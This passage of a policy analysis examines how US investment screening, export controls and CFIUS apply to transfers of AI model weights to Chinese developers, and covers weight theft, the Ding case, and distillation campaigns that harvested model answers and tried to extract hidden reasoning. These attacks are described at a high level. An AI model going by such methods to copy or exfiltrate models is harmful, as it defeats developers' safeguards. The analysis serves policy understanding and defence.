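| It licenses the weights for a fee and takes no equity | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless the contract amounts to a joint venture | Export controls, which no longer list weights |
| A Chinese company buys it | Not covered, unless the sellers take shares in the buyer | The same | CFIUS |

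### The same weights with and without equity

The Shanghai developer wants to adapt the Seattle model for Chinese banks. In a joint venture, the two companies would set up a new company in Shanghai, with each owning half. The Shanghai developer would put in $100 million, and the Seattle company would put in a copy of the weights, which the partners value at the same amount. The venture would fine-tune the model on Chinese financial documents and sell it.

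Part 850 prohibits this deal. The partner is Chinese, the Seattle company knows what the venture will do, and fine-tuning a model for sale counts as developing one. The computing operations used to train the original model count toward the venture's total, which puts its system at twenty times the prohibition threshold. If Treasury valued the deal at the Seattle company's $100 million contribution, the maximum civil penalty would be $200 million.

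The Seattle company and the Shanghai developer could also make this deal without forming a new company. The Seattle company would copy the file to a server in Shanghai for $100 million and get no shares, board seats or profits. The Shanghai developer would do the same fine-tuning and sell the result to the same banks. Part 850 doesn't cover this deal because licensing technology isn't one of its six kinds of covered transaction, so the Seattle company wouldn't have to notify Treasury and would face no penalty.

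The licensing deal may even leave the weights less protected than the joint venture would. In the joint venture, the Seattle company has half the votes, so it could insist that its own staff run the servers and could veto a sale to the army. After the licensing deal, it has only a contract, which it might have to enforce in a Chinese court against a company that already has the weights.

Treasury's distinction makes more sense for know-how than for weights. A partner that earns half the profits every year has a reason to send engineers, fix problems and supply the next version, while a licensor that has already collected a flat fee has little reason to. But a copy of the weights works without further help from the company that trained the model.

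A licence that would otherwise fall outside the rule can come within it if the Shanghai developer pays with its own shares, or with a note that converts into shares, because the Seattle company then acquires an interest in a covered foreign person. It isn't entirely clear whether Part 850 would prohibit the deal or only require a notice. On the day it issues the shares, the developer is in the notifiable class because its own largest model took 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train. But the model supplied under the same contract will move it into the prohibited class, and the Seattle company could hardly claim not to know that.

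The Seattle company could take a royalty of 10 percent of the developer's sales for ten years without making a covered transaction, because Part 850's provision on profit shares applies to loans. The royalty would give the company much the same reason to keep helping the developer as shares would.

The licence can still affect the Shanghai developer's status under Part 850 indirectly. Once the developer sells its version of the Seattle model, it counts as having developed a system that took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the Delaware fund can't buy more of its private shares. If the developer runs the model unmodified, the developer's classification doesn't change.

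A deal can combine a joint venture with a licence. In 2016 the American processor company AMD formed two joint ventures with a Chinese partner, THATIC, and licensed processor designs to them for $293 million plus royalties. In June 2019 the Commerce Department added THATIC and both ventures to its Entity List, which restricted what Americans could send them later but couldn't take back the designs. The deal involved chips, not weights, and predated Part 850. The only penalty Treasury has announced under Part 850 was for failing to file notice of a small share purchase. Companies seldom publish licence terms, so a deal over weights could exist without outsiders knowing.

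### Contracts under the proposal

According to Holland & Knight, the proposed Part 851 would cover a joint venture whether or not the partners form a new entity. Legal 500's *Implementing COINS* (2026), which is about biotechnology deals, adds that a joint venture can count even if nobody issues equity. So the Seattle company couldn't escape the ban merely by replacing the jointly owned company with a contract that did the same job.

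It isn't clear when a licence becomes a joint venture, and Legal 500 warns that the boundary needs additional analysis. Suppose the Seattle company sends engineers to Shanghai for a year, a committee from both companies chooses the customers, and the two split the revenue. This is effectively a joint venture even if the contract calls it a licence, and the proposal would probably prohibit it. Delivering a single file for a single fee looks much more like a sale. Most real licences would fall somewhere between, since a buyer that pays $100 million for a model will usually want help installing it and a right to updates.

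The proposal also deals with contracts that accompany an investment. Holland & Knight reports that the proposal would exempt contracts and purchases of material inputs that are "secondary to a covered transaction", but not contracts that transfer technology or technical knowledge. An American company that built a factory in China, for example, could use the exemption to buy raw materials but not to supply the factory with designs.

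The proposal probably doesn't cover a licence with no investment beside it, unless the licence's terms make it a joint venture. A contract that transfers technology to a Chinese AI developer doesn't become a covered transaction just by losing an exception. It would still have to be one of the listed kinds of deal, and the lists that Holland & Knight and the National Law Review give include equity, certain loans, joint ventures and new operations, but not a licence on its own. The exception also applies only to contracts that are secondary to a covered transaction.

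The rule is harder to apply if the Seattle company bought 3 percent of the Shanghai developer in 2026 and licensed its weights to the developer in 2027. Treasury might argue that the purchase and the licence were parts of one arrangement. The company would answer that it bought the shares under the old rule and that the licence was a separate sale. Treasury has asked for comments on the scope of "contractual arrangements", so the final rule may settle this.

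The proposal's treatment of licences has already somewhat reassured drug companies. *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proposal spares large drug makers' licensing deals with China despite its broad ban on biotechnology investment. Legal 500 says only that the proposal wouldn't categorically prohibit all licensing of drug candidates developed in China. The comparison helps the Seattle company only partly, because in a typical drug deal the American company pays for Chinese technology, whereas the Seattle company would be sending its own technology to China.

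### Export controls on weights

Whatever Treasury decides about joint ventures, export control is the more natural tool for a licence like this one, because the licence sends a file from Seattle to Shanghai. The US government briefly adopted an export control on weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 training operations. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes the rule as the first to impose export controls on weights, with a licence requirement that applied worldwide.

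The Seattle model would have been over the threshold, so the company would have needed an export licence before copying the file to Shanghai, under either the joint venture or the licensing deal. A closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been under the threshold, although Part 850 prohibits investment in a company that develops a model of that size. For models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the government would therefore have restricted American investment in a Chinese model's developer but not exports of an equally large American model.

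The Bureau also anticipated that a Chinese company could set up a US subsidiary, have it pay an American cloud provider to train a model, and collect the weights in the United States. Faegre Drinker reports that, under the rule's guidance, cloud providers should treat training an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and handing over the weights as a warning sign.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with the weights control, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that the Bureau wouldn't enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. But the announcement was a press release, and the rule remained in the regulations. Pillsbury describes companies making their own judgements about the risk of ignoring it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth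 Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine the press release's legal status.

The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when a new Commerce rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule and deleted the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Seattle company therefore no longer needs an export licence just because its file contains the weights of a very large model.

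If the Shanghai developer were on the Entity List, the Seattle company would probably still need an export licence to send it the weights, since a listing generally covers anything subject to US export rules, including items with no category of their own. The list protects weights only from companies the government has already identified, and a listed company can set up an unlisted affiliate.

### Remote access to chips

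The November 2026 rule that deleted the weights category also added a control on remote access. Chinese companies can't easily import the most advanced American chips, but they can rent time on chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. A data centre's operator may also need a licence when it starts serving such customers with chips it already has.

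This control doesn't apply to weights. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the items the control covers as advanced chips, the equipment that contains them, and associated software and technology. "Associated" here means belonging to the chips, which doesn't include a model that runs on them. The Seattle company could therefore send its weights to Shanghai without coming under this control.

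The rule affects some of the ways a Chinese company might get or use a model. WilmerHale notes that, under the rule's provisions on linked data centres, suppliers have to consider whether a permitted customer is using the chips to train or provide AI models for an entity in China. If a company in Singapore rents chips in Malaysia, trains a model and delivers the weights to the Shanghai developer, the arrangement could require a licence. But if the Singapore company already had the weights, delivering them wouldn't use any chips.

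The rule also doesn't make it very hard for a Chinese developer to run a model whose weights it already has. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a Commerce Department measure of chip speed. One of Nvidia's H100 chips rates about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the Seattle model's weights would fill thirteen, and a working service might need sixteen. The Shanghai developer could rent enough chips abroad to run more than forty copies without reaching the limit, and each copy could serve many users at once. It would reach the limit much sooner if it trained a model of that size.

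WilmerHale questions whether Commerce has the legal authority for all of this. The Bureau had advised that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider doesn't ship any "commodity, software, or technology" to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. Copying a weights file to Shanghai does ship something, so Commerce's authority over weights looks firmer than its authority over remote computing. But the November rule controls remote computing and leaves weights out.

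According to WilmerHale, the Bureau announced the rule deleting the weights control as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. Less than four weeks earlier, Treasury had proposed to ban investment in nearly every private Chinese AI developer. The deletion changed little in practice, though, because the government had never enforced the control. As a result of the deletion, the Seattle company now faces a ban on forming a joint venture with the Shanghai developer but no comparable ban on selling it the weights.

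### A subsidiary in China

The Seattle company might prefer to keep full ownership and open a subsidiary in Shanghai, which would put the weights on local servers and sell access to Chinese customers.

Under Part 850, whether a Seattle company can set up a subsidiary in Shanghai and give it model weights depends on what the subsidiary does with them. If its staff fine-tune the model for Chinese customers, the subsidiary becomes a Chinese company that develops a prohibited system, and the Seattle company can't set it up. The exception for dealings within a company covers such work only if the subsidiary was already doing it before 2 January 2025. If the staff only run the model, Part 850 doesn't apply because they aren't developing anything. In both cases the weights are on the subsidiary's servers, equally available to someone in Shanghai who wants them.

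The Chinese government might be able to get the weights without a break-in, by ordering the subsidiary's managers to hand them over. The Treasury Department based its case for the outbound rule partly on Beijing's power to make companies hand over technology, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A manager who lives in Shanghai has strong reasons to obey such an order even if the parent company in Seattle objects.

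The outbound rule wouldn't make the Seattle company responsible for this. The company has a duty to prevent its subsidiary's prohibited transactions, and the proposal would keep that duty, according to the National Law Review. But the duty applies only to investments, and handing over a file under a government order isn't an investment.

The proposal would probably stop the Seattle company from opening the subsidiary. Its wider definition of "develop" includes work done with affiliates, which Akin reports would include a company's parent. Treasury could therefore treat a Shanghai subsidiary that sells its parent's model as a developer, even if the subsidiary never changes the weights. This is one of the few cases where the proposal's breadth would directly protect American weights. The protection would be partial, because the ban applies to setting up or expanding operations and doesn't require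 a company to remove weights from a subsidiary it already has.

The Seattle company could also put the weights in China without a subsidiary by renting servers from a Chinese cloud company. If the cloud company only stored and ran the model, the contract would involve no equity and probably no joint venture. The cloud company would have to obey the same Chinese laws as a subsidiary, and the Seattle company would have less control over the cloud company's staff than over a subsidiary's.

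### One director on two boards

The partner who manages the Delaware fund's AI investments already sits on the Seattle company's board. After the fund buys its 8 percent of the Shanghai developer, she joins the developer's board as well.

Part 850 covers the fund's purchase and allows it with a notice. Her board seat isn't a separate covered transaction, but it does subject her to the ban on knowingly directing prohibited deals. If the Shanghai developer wanted to buy a Chinese company that makes AI exclusively for mass surveillance, she would have to stay out of the decision, because an American couldn't make that purchase.

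A licence for the Seattle company's model isn't a covered transaction, so a director who sits on both companies' boards could vote for it on both without violating Part 850. The Seattle company's other directors would probably want her to recuse herself because of the conflict of interest, and corporate law gives them good grounds to insist.

She would have trouble getting the weights herself. A director of a Delaware company may examine its books and records for a purpose reasonably related to her position, but she would struggle to show that she needed a copy of the weights for such a purpose. What she learns about security may matter more. Directors hear which risks worry the security team, what the company has decided not to spend money on, and sometimes where an audit found weaknesses. If she repeated any of that in Shanghai, it could help someone plan a theft.

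Her duties to the Seattle company and trade secret law both forbid this. US antitrust law also generally bars anyone from being a director of two competing corporations, though it might not apply if the Shanghai developer did little business in the United States. Enforcing these laws depends largely on the Seattle company or a prosecutor finding out what she said, and a conversation leaves less evidence than a copied file.

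The proposal would ban the fund's purchase if it happened after the new rule took effect. Part 850 would still govern earlier deals, so the proposal wouldn't necessarily affect a purchase already made. She could keep her seat, but the fund couldn't buy more of the private shares. If the developer kept issuing new shares, the fund's 8 percent stake would shrink, and other investors might eventually take the seat.

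If a Gulf investor who wasn't a US person held both seats, the outbound rule wouldn't restrict him. CFIUS could examine his investment in the Seattle company, since it can review some minority stakes that give a foreigner a seat on the board of a US business with sensitive technology.

### A Chinese buyer

In the last deal, the Shanghai developer buys the Seattle company. The purchase would give it the weights, the training code, the records of failed experiments and the contracts of the engineers who ran them.

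Part 850 generally doesn't apply to the Shanghai developer's purchase of the Seattle company, because the money comes into the United States. It could apply to the sellers if they took shares in the developer as part of the price, since they would then be Americans acquiring equity in a covered foreign person. An all-cash deal would avoid this. After the sale, the Seattle company would be wholly Chinese-owned. Part 850's ownership test doesn't depend on where a company is registered, so Americans would apparently be barred from investing in the Seattle company.

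CFIUS is the main obstacle to a Chinese company buying an American AI developer, because its review can end with the president blocking the purchase. Buying through an American company doesn't avoid a review, because CFIUS treats US-incorporated entities as foreign persons if foreign nationals control them, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. CFIUS seems very unlikely to approve the sale of a leading American AI developer to a Chinese competitor.

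But the parties don't have to notify CFIUS of every deal, and the November export rule may have removed one reason they would have to report this one. When the government proposed changing the filing requirement, Steptoe explained that a filing would be mandatory if the US business develops critical technology that it would need US authorisation to export to the buyer. While weights had an export control category, even an unenforced one, CFIUS could have argued that the Seattle model met this test. Without that category, the weights alone probably don't meet it, though the company might still have to file for other reasons, such as a large foreign government stake in the buyer.

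CFIUS can open a review on its own initiative, and it would surely notice the purchase of a well-known developer. It could more easily miss the sale of a small laboratory that has a good model but no money left. The laboratory's owners might accept a quick cash offer from an American company whose Chinese owners nobody has investigated. If CFIUS discovered the purchase a month later, the president could order the buyer to sell the laboratory, but the buyer could already have copied the weights many times, since a one-terabyte file takes about thirteen minutes to send on a ten-gigabit connection.

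## Theft, distillation and open release: routes that involve no investment

Every deal described so far began with a contract or a purchase of shares, but a Chinese developer can benefit from the Seattle model without either. It can obtain stolen weights, train its own model on the Seattle model's answers, or download the weights if the Seattle company publishes them. Part 850 doesn't apply to any of these routes, because no American acquires a stake in a Chinese company. The proposed Part 851 would close many more Chinese companies to American investors, but it wouldn't cover these routes either.

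### Stealing the weights

Later work builds on the list of theft methods in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. The report identifies 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights, and assesses how feasible each is for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. It also defines five levels of security that a developer could aim for. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the vectors fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials.

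The outbound rule could block one of these methods only if an American purchase of a stake in a Chinese company were a step in the theft, and such a case is hard to construct. If the Delaware fund buys 8 percent of the Shanghai developer, the developer gets money but no access to the Seattle company's systems. An investor could help a thief more by buying into the Seattle company and learning who has access to the weights, but that would be a matter for CFIUS. The closest exception is the director who sits on both companies' boards, but the rule doesn't restrict what information she passes on.

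Probably none of the 38 theft methods in the inventory depends on a covered transaction. Even if one did, its share of the list would be a poor measure of the risk, because the inventory counts kinds of attack, not actual thefts, and a single method could account for most real attempts.

RAND has since extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the ideas and techniques that go into building a model. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five security levels for insights. RAND concludes that insights are harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its engineers must know the insights to do their jobs, and they retain that knowledge outside work. RAND doesn't consider the problem hopeless, and notes that most leading developers may already follow many of the measures for the lower levels.

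American investors have somewhat more to do with this problem, because they can help a Chinese developer hire such engineers, but the rule doesn't cover the hiring.

### The Ding case

The best-known prosecution for stealing American AI technology involved know-how rather than model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, while working at Google. The trade secrets covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This material could help a company build better infrastructure for training models, but the company would still have to train its own.

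Ding wanted to use it to start a business. By June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies as Rongshu. Prosecutors said he began attending investor meetings around December 2022. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In a November 2023 document, the company wrote of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

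The Justice Department didn't name the investors Ding approached or give their nationalities. In late 2023 he also sought support from a government-backed programme in Shanghai, one of several that use funding and investment to attract technical talent to China.

Part 850 didn't exist then. If it had, it might have kept American funds out of Zhisuan, but Ding started uploading the files in May 2022, before he founded the company. The rule could also have applied to Ding. He became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, so he would have been a US person, and a US person who sets up a Chinese company to do covered work can be making a covered transaction. Whether Zhisuan's work would have counted depends partly on the rule's provisions for computing hardware.

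That might have given prosecutors another charge. A wilful violation of the outbound rule carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to 10 for each count of trade secret theft. But the charge would have concerned his company, not the copying. The rule probably wouldn't have deterred him either. Prosecutors said he hid both Chinese companies from Google and had an intern use his identification card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China. He would have been unlikely to file a notice with Treasury.

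A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge overturned the espionage counts on 20 August because the evidence didn't prove that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the judge sentenced him on 1 September to 12 months in prison less one day, after finding that the standard range of zero to six months didn't reflect how serious the theft was.

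Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). The outbound rule can't single out a company for benefiting from a theft, as sanctions can, because it classifies companies by what they develop and who owns them.

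### What distillation copies

The Shanghai developer can distill the Seattle company's model with only a customer account and no break-in. After training on millions of the Seattle model's answers, the Shanghai model may answer many questions much as the original would.

The two models still have different weights. The Shanghai model may have a tenth as many, arranged in another way, and many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same answers. The text that leaves Seattle doesn't contain the model's 500 billion weights, so the developer can't fine-tune the Seattle model itself. The developer's own model will probably also lack abilities that its questions never touched on, while a thief with the weights file would get all of them.

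A copied model also falls behind when the original improves. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that it released a new model while the Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting answers from an older one. Within 24 hours, it says, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model.

Distillers particularly want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because a model in training learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. American developers therefore hide or summarise much of this reasoning, and many of the 2026 accusations concern attempts to extract it.

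Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. If both findings are right, distillation can do some of the damage that people fear from stolen weights. But Anthropic wants governments to act against distillation, and other researchers would need to repeat the work before anyone relied on the size of the effect.

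### The accusations

OpenAI began worrying about distillation shortly after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and opened an investigation with Microsoft, according to the news site TechInformed. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI also claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to the legal journal Just Security. On 13 February, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning.

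Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It counts exchanges, each of which is a request to Claude and the reply.

| Developer | February 2026 disclosure | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
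| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused, no count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | Accused, no count |

Between the two publications, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba alone. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports the letter's figures as nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter on Lawfare, dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June. The September figure is five times as large but covers a longer and mostly later period.

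The replies in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess. That is 2 percent of the 15 trillion tokens that trained the Shanghai developer's model in the earlier example. This is too little distilled text to replace ordinary training data, but it could matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks.

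The counts also include exchanges that a developer didn't use directly as training examples. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's requests asked Claude to clean up reasoning the company had already collected. It also says that Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as the work of its Kimi model. In doing so, Moonshot apparently sent Anthropic surveillance footage that a user with likely ties to the Chinese military had uploaded for analysis.

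On 30 September 2026 OpenAI also reported a campaign against its models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, all following a pattern meant to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign, but wasn't sure that everyone involved was working together. It said the attempts didn't necessarily succeed.

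Late in October the news site The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that none of the three companies had confirmed this, and that no one had independently published server logs or training data to support it.

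### Replies and evidence

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on 9 September 2026, after the NSA, FBI and CISA had issued a warning about distillation. It called the claims factually and legally groundless and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation.

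*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who attributed the claims to "technological hegemony anxiety" and accused Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was written. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

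American companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories broke its terms by using fraudulent accounts. Most of this would be a breach of contract, though a customer who pays with a stolen card also commits a crime.

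Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. It hasn't published the underlying records, which would also contain customers' data. The strongest independent evidence comes from security researchers who extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July 2026 and reported it to the companies, which then fixed the vulnerability. Their work confirms that such extraction was possible, but not who else did it.

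The US government has sided with the laboratories. In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged "coordinated campaigns" involving tens of thousands of accounts. Officials may have their own evidence, or may have relied on what the laboratories told them.

Anthropic has a stake in the argument beyond its own revenue, because it supports chip export controls. Critics cite rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, and that criticism is weaker if the progress came partly from Claude. Even so, three of Anthropic's American competitors have reported similar campaigns, and it seems likely that Chinese developers harvested answers on a large scale. It is far less certain how much this improved their models, because nobody outside those developers knows what they trained on.

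### Refusing the customers

The outbound rule doesn't cover distillation. A distiller is a customer, so any money it pays goes to the American company, and nobody acquires shares. The American model's training compute may count towards the Chinese developer's total under Part 850, but that affects who can invest in the developer, not whether it can keep querying the model. Alibaba and Xiaomi are also listed companies, and neither version of the rule would generally stop Americans from buying their ordinary shares.

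The laboratories therefore have to protect themselves mostly by refusing customers. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It can require suspicious customers to prove their identity and ban those who don't. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start, and its early estimate is that new safeguards cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99 percent.

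A ban based on ownership has the same problem as Part 850's ownership tests, because the seller has to know who is behind the buyer. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company, with no obvious link to MiniMax, that resells access to American models and probably keeps the conversations for training. It also says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. This didn't require an account, so no ban on customers could have stopped the purchase.

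Blocking distillation at one company can also move it to another. The Information's sources said Anthropic's tighter defences pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Uren thinks the United States won't beat the trade in distilled capabilities, but he wrote that in July, before Anthropic reported its largest reductions. It is too early to know whether those reductions will last.

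### Open release

When a company publishes its model weights, anyone can download them and run them on their own chips, so the company has no need to prevent theft. The licence may set conditions, such as a limit on commercial use, but the company can do little to enforce them against a developer in China that it can't identify.

Chinese developers use such weights openly. In January 2025 DeepSeek published two versions of R1 that it had built on Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta offers for download. Meta's licence lets other companies modify the models and distribute the results. DeepSeek again used distillation, but with its own R1 as the teacher and American weights as the starting point for the student.

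Downloading published weights involves no investor and no contract of the kind Treasury regulates. Export controls weren't designed to stop it either, since the AI Diffusion Rule covered only the weights of closed models before the government abandoned it. The outbound rule matters only if a company that has modified the weights later seeks American investors. Part 850 could then bar them from investing in the Hangzhou start-up in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a published American model for law firms, even though the start-up had every right to use the weights.

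If a Chinese developer distills Claude by training a model on its answers and then publishes the weights, anyone can download a rough imitation of abilities that Anthropic sells only to approved customers. Anthropic warned in February that this would spread those abilities beyond any single government's control.

### Known thefts of weights

No one has publicly confirmed that a Chinese developer obtained the unpublished weights of a leading American model in any of these cases. Ding took designs and software for supercomputers. The distillation accusations concern answers and reasoning, and OpenAI said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators hadn't compromised a database or broken its encryption.

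In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anybody to copy. Meta later published the weights of Llama's successors itself.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, whereas distillers have to send many requests to the provider's servers, where the provider can count them. A company that discovered a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency that discovered one might want to protect its source.

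## How less American capital could change the threat to US weights

The thefts and distillation campaigns described so far didn't depend on American investors, but the outbound rule could still have an indirect effect. A Chinese developer with less American money might buy fewer chips and hire fewer good engineers, which might make it worse at stealing American weights or at running and improving a stolen model.

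Supporters of the rule rely mainly on the first step. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". He may be right, but how much the rule slows Chinese developers depends on how much American money they were getting.

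### The American share before the rule

The most detailed count of American investment in Chinese AI companies covers 2015 to 2021. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made it using Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding. American investors took part in 401 of the 2,299 deals, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in the period.

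The American share of the money was lower than 37 percent, because that figure counts the full value of every deal that included an American investor. How much the Americans contributed to each deal was unknown, so if an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counted. About 91 percent of the American deals were venture investments, many in very young companies.

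According to Winston & Strawn's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of US Venture Capital Firms* (2023), the Georgetown study said screening was unlikely to have a "long-term crippling effect" on Chinese AI, because companies could raise money elsewhere. It still described the American deals and the help that came with them as deserving further investigation. In *Ngor Luong Testimony* (2024), Luong, a co-author of the study, recommended a carefully limited programme, coordinated with allies, to keep American capital from aiding military AI.

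Much of the American money left before the rule took effect. American investors provided over 20 percent of funding for Chinese start-ups in 2017 and 2018, but under 2 percent in early 2025, a few months after Part 850 took effect, according to Dealroom data reported by China Innovation Watch. These figures cover all start-ups, not only AI companies. InvestmentNews' *US venture capitalists gain greater access to China* reports that funding rounds with American participants totaled about $200 million in the second quarter of 2023, just before Biden signed his order.

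Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* also says that American investment was already declining when the order came. Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *US Outbound Investment Screening Programme Targeting Investments in Chinese Tech Companies* (2023) cites this decline as one reason to expect no major effect on Chinese technology. Bauerle Danzman's *Statement for the Record* (2024) found that Americans were still the main overseas investors in China, mostly through venture capital, although the amounts had fallen substantially.

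Chinese investors were pulling back too. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reports that yuan funds had cut their spending and that Chinese start-ups had raised only $26 billion by September 2024. Anyone who simply compared funding before and after January 2025 would therefore blame the rule for a slump that started earlier and had other causes.

Crowdfund Insider's *China's AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors* reports that all foreign investors accounted for 7.1 percent of AI deal value in 2025, down from peaks near 10 percent, and for less than 3 percent of AI deals. Even those peaks are far below Georgetown's 37 percent. The two sources count differently, but the gap suggests that Americans supplied much less money than the Georgetown figure might imply.

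### Who pays for the leading developers

DeepSeek had published its V3 and R1 models before it took any outside investment. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, founder Liang Wenfeng owned nearly 90 percent of the company until its first funding round in 2026. He then put in about $3 billion of the $7.4 billion raised, and a state AI fund added around $150 million. An American ban on investing in DeepSeek would not have affected the company's funding before that round.

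According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), most investors in the round put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no voting rights and can't sell for five years, while the state fund kept its votes. Liang evidently didn't want the investors' advice, and these terms leave little room for the managerial assistance that worries Treasury.

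DeepSeek raised a second round in November 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that a new investment vehicle holds 17.3 percent of the company, at a post-round valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. The stake is therefore worth about 106 billion yuan, or a little under $16 billion, which is consistent with the total in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

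The largest outside contributors were affiliates of the internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL, each with about 9.6 percent of the round. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, contributed about 7.7 percent. Yicai also names carmakers, phone makers and Chinese venture firms as investors, but no American or Gulf fund.

DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in its two rounds, more than half of what Chinese AI companies raised in all 401 deals with American participants over the seven years of the Georgetown study.

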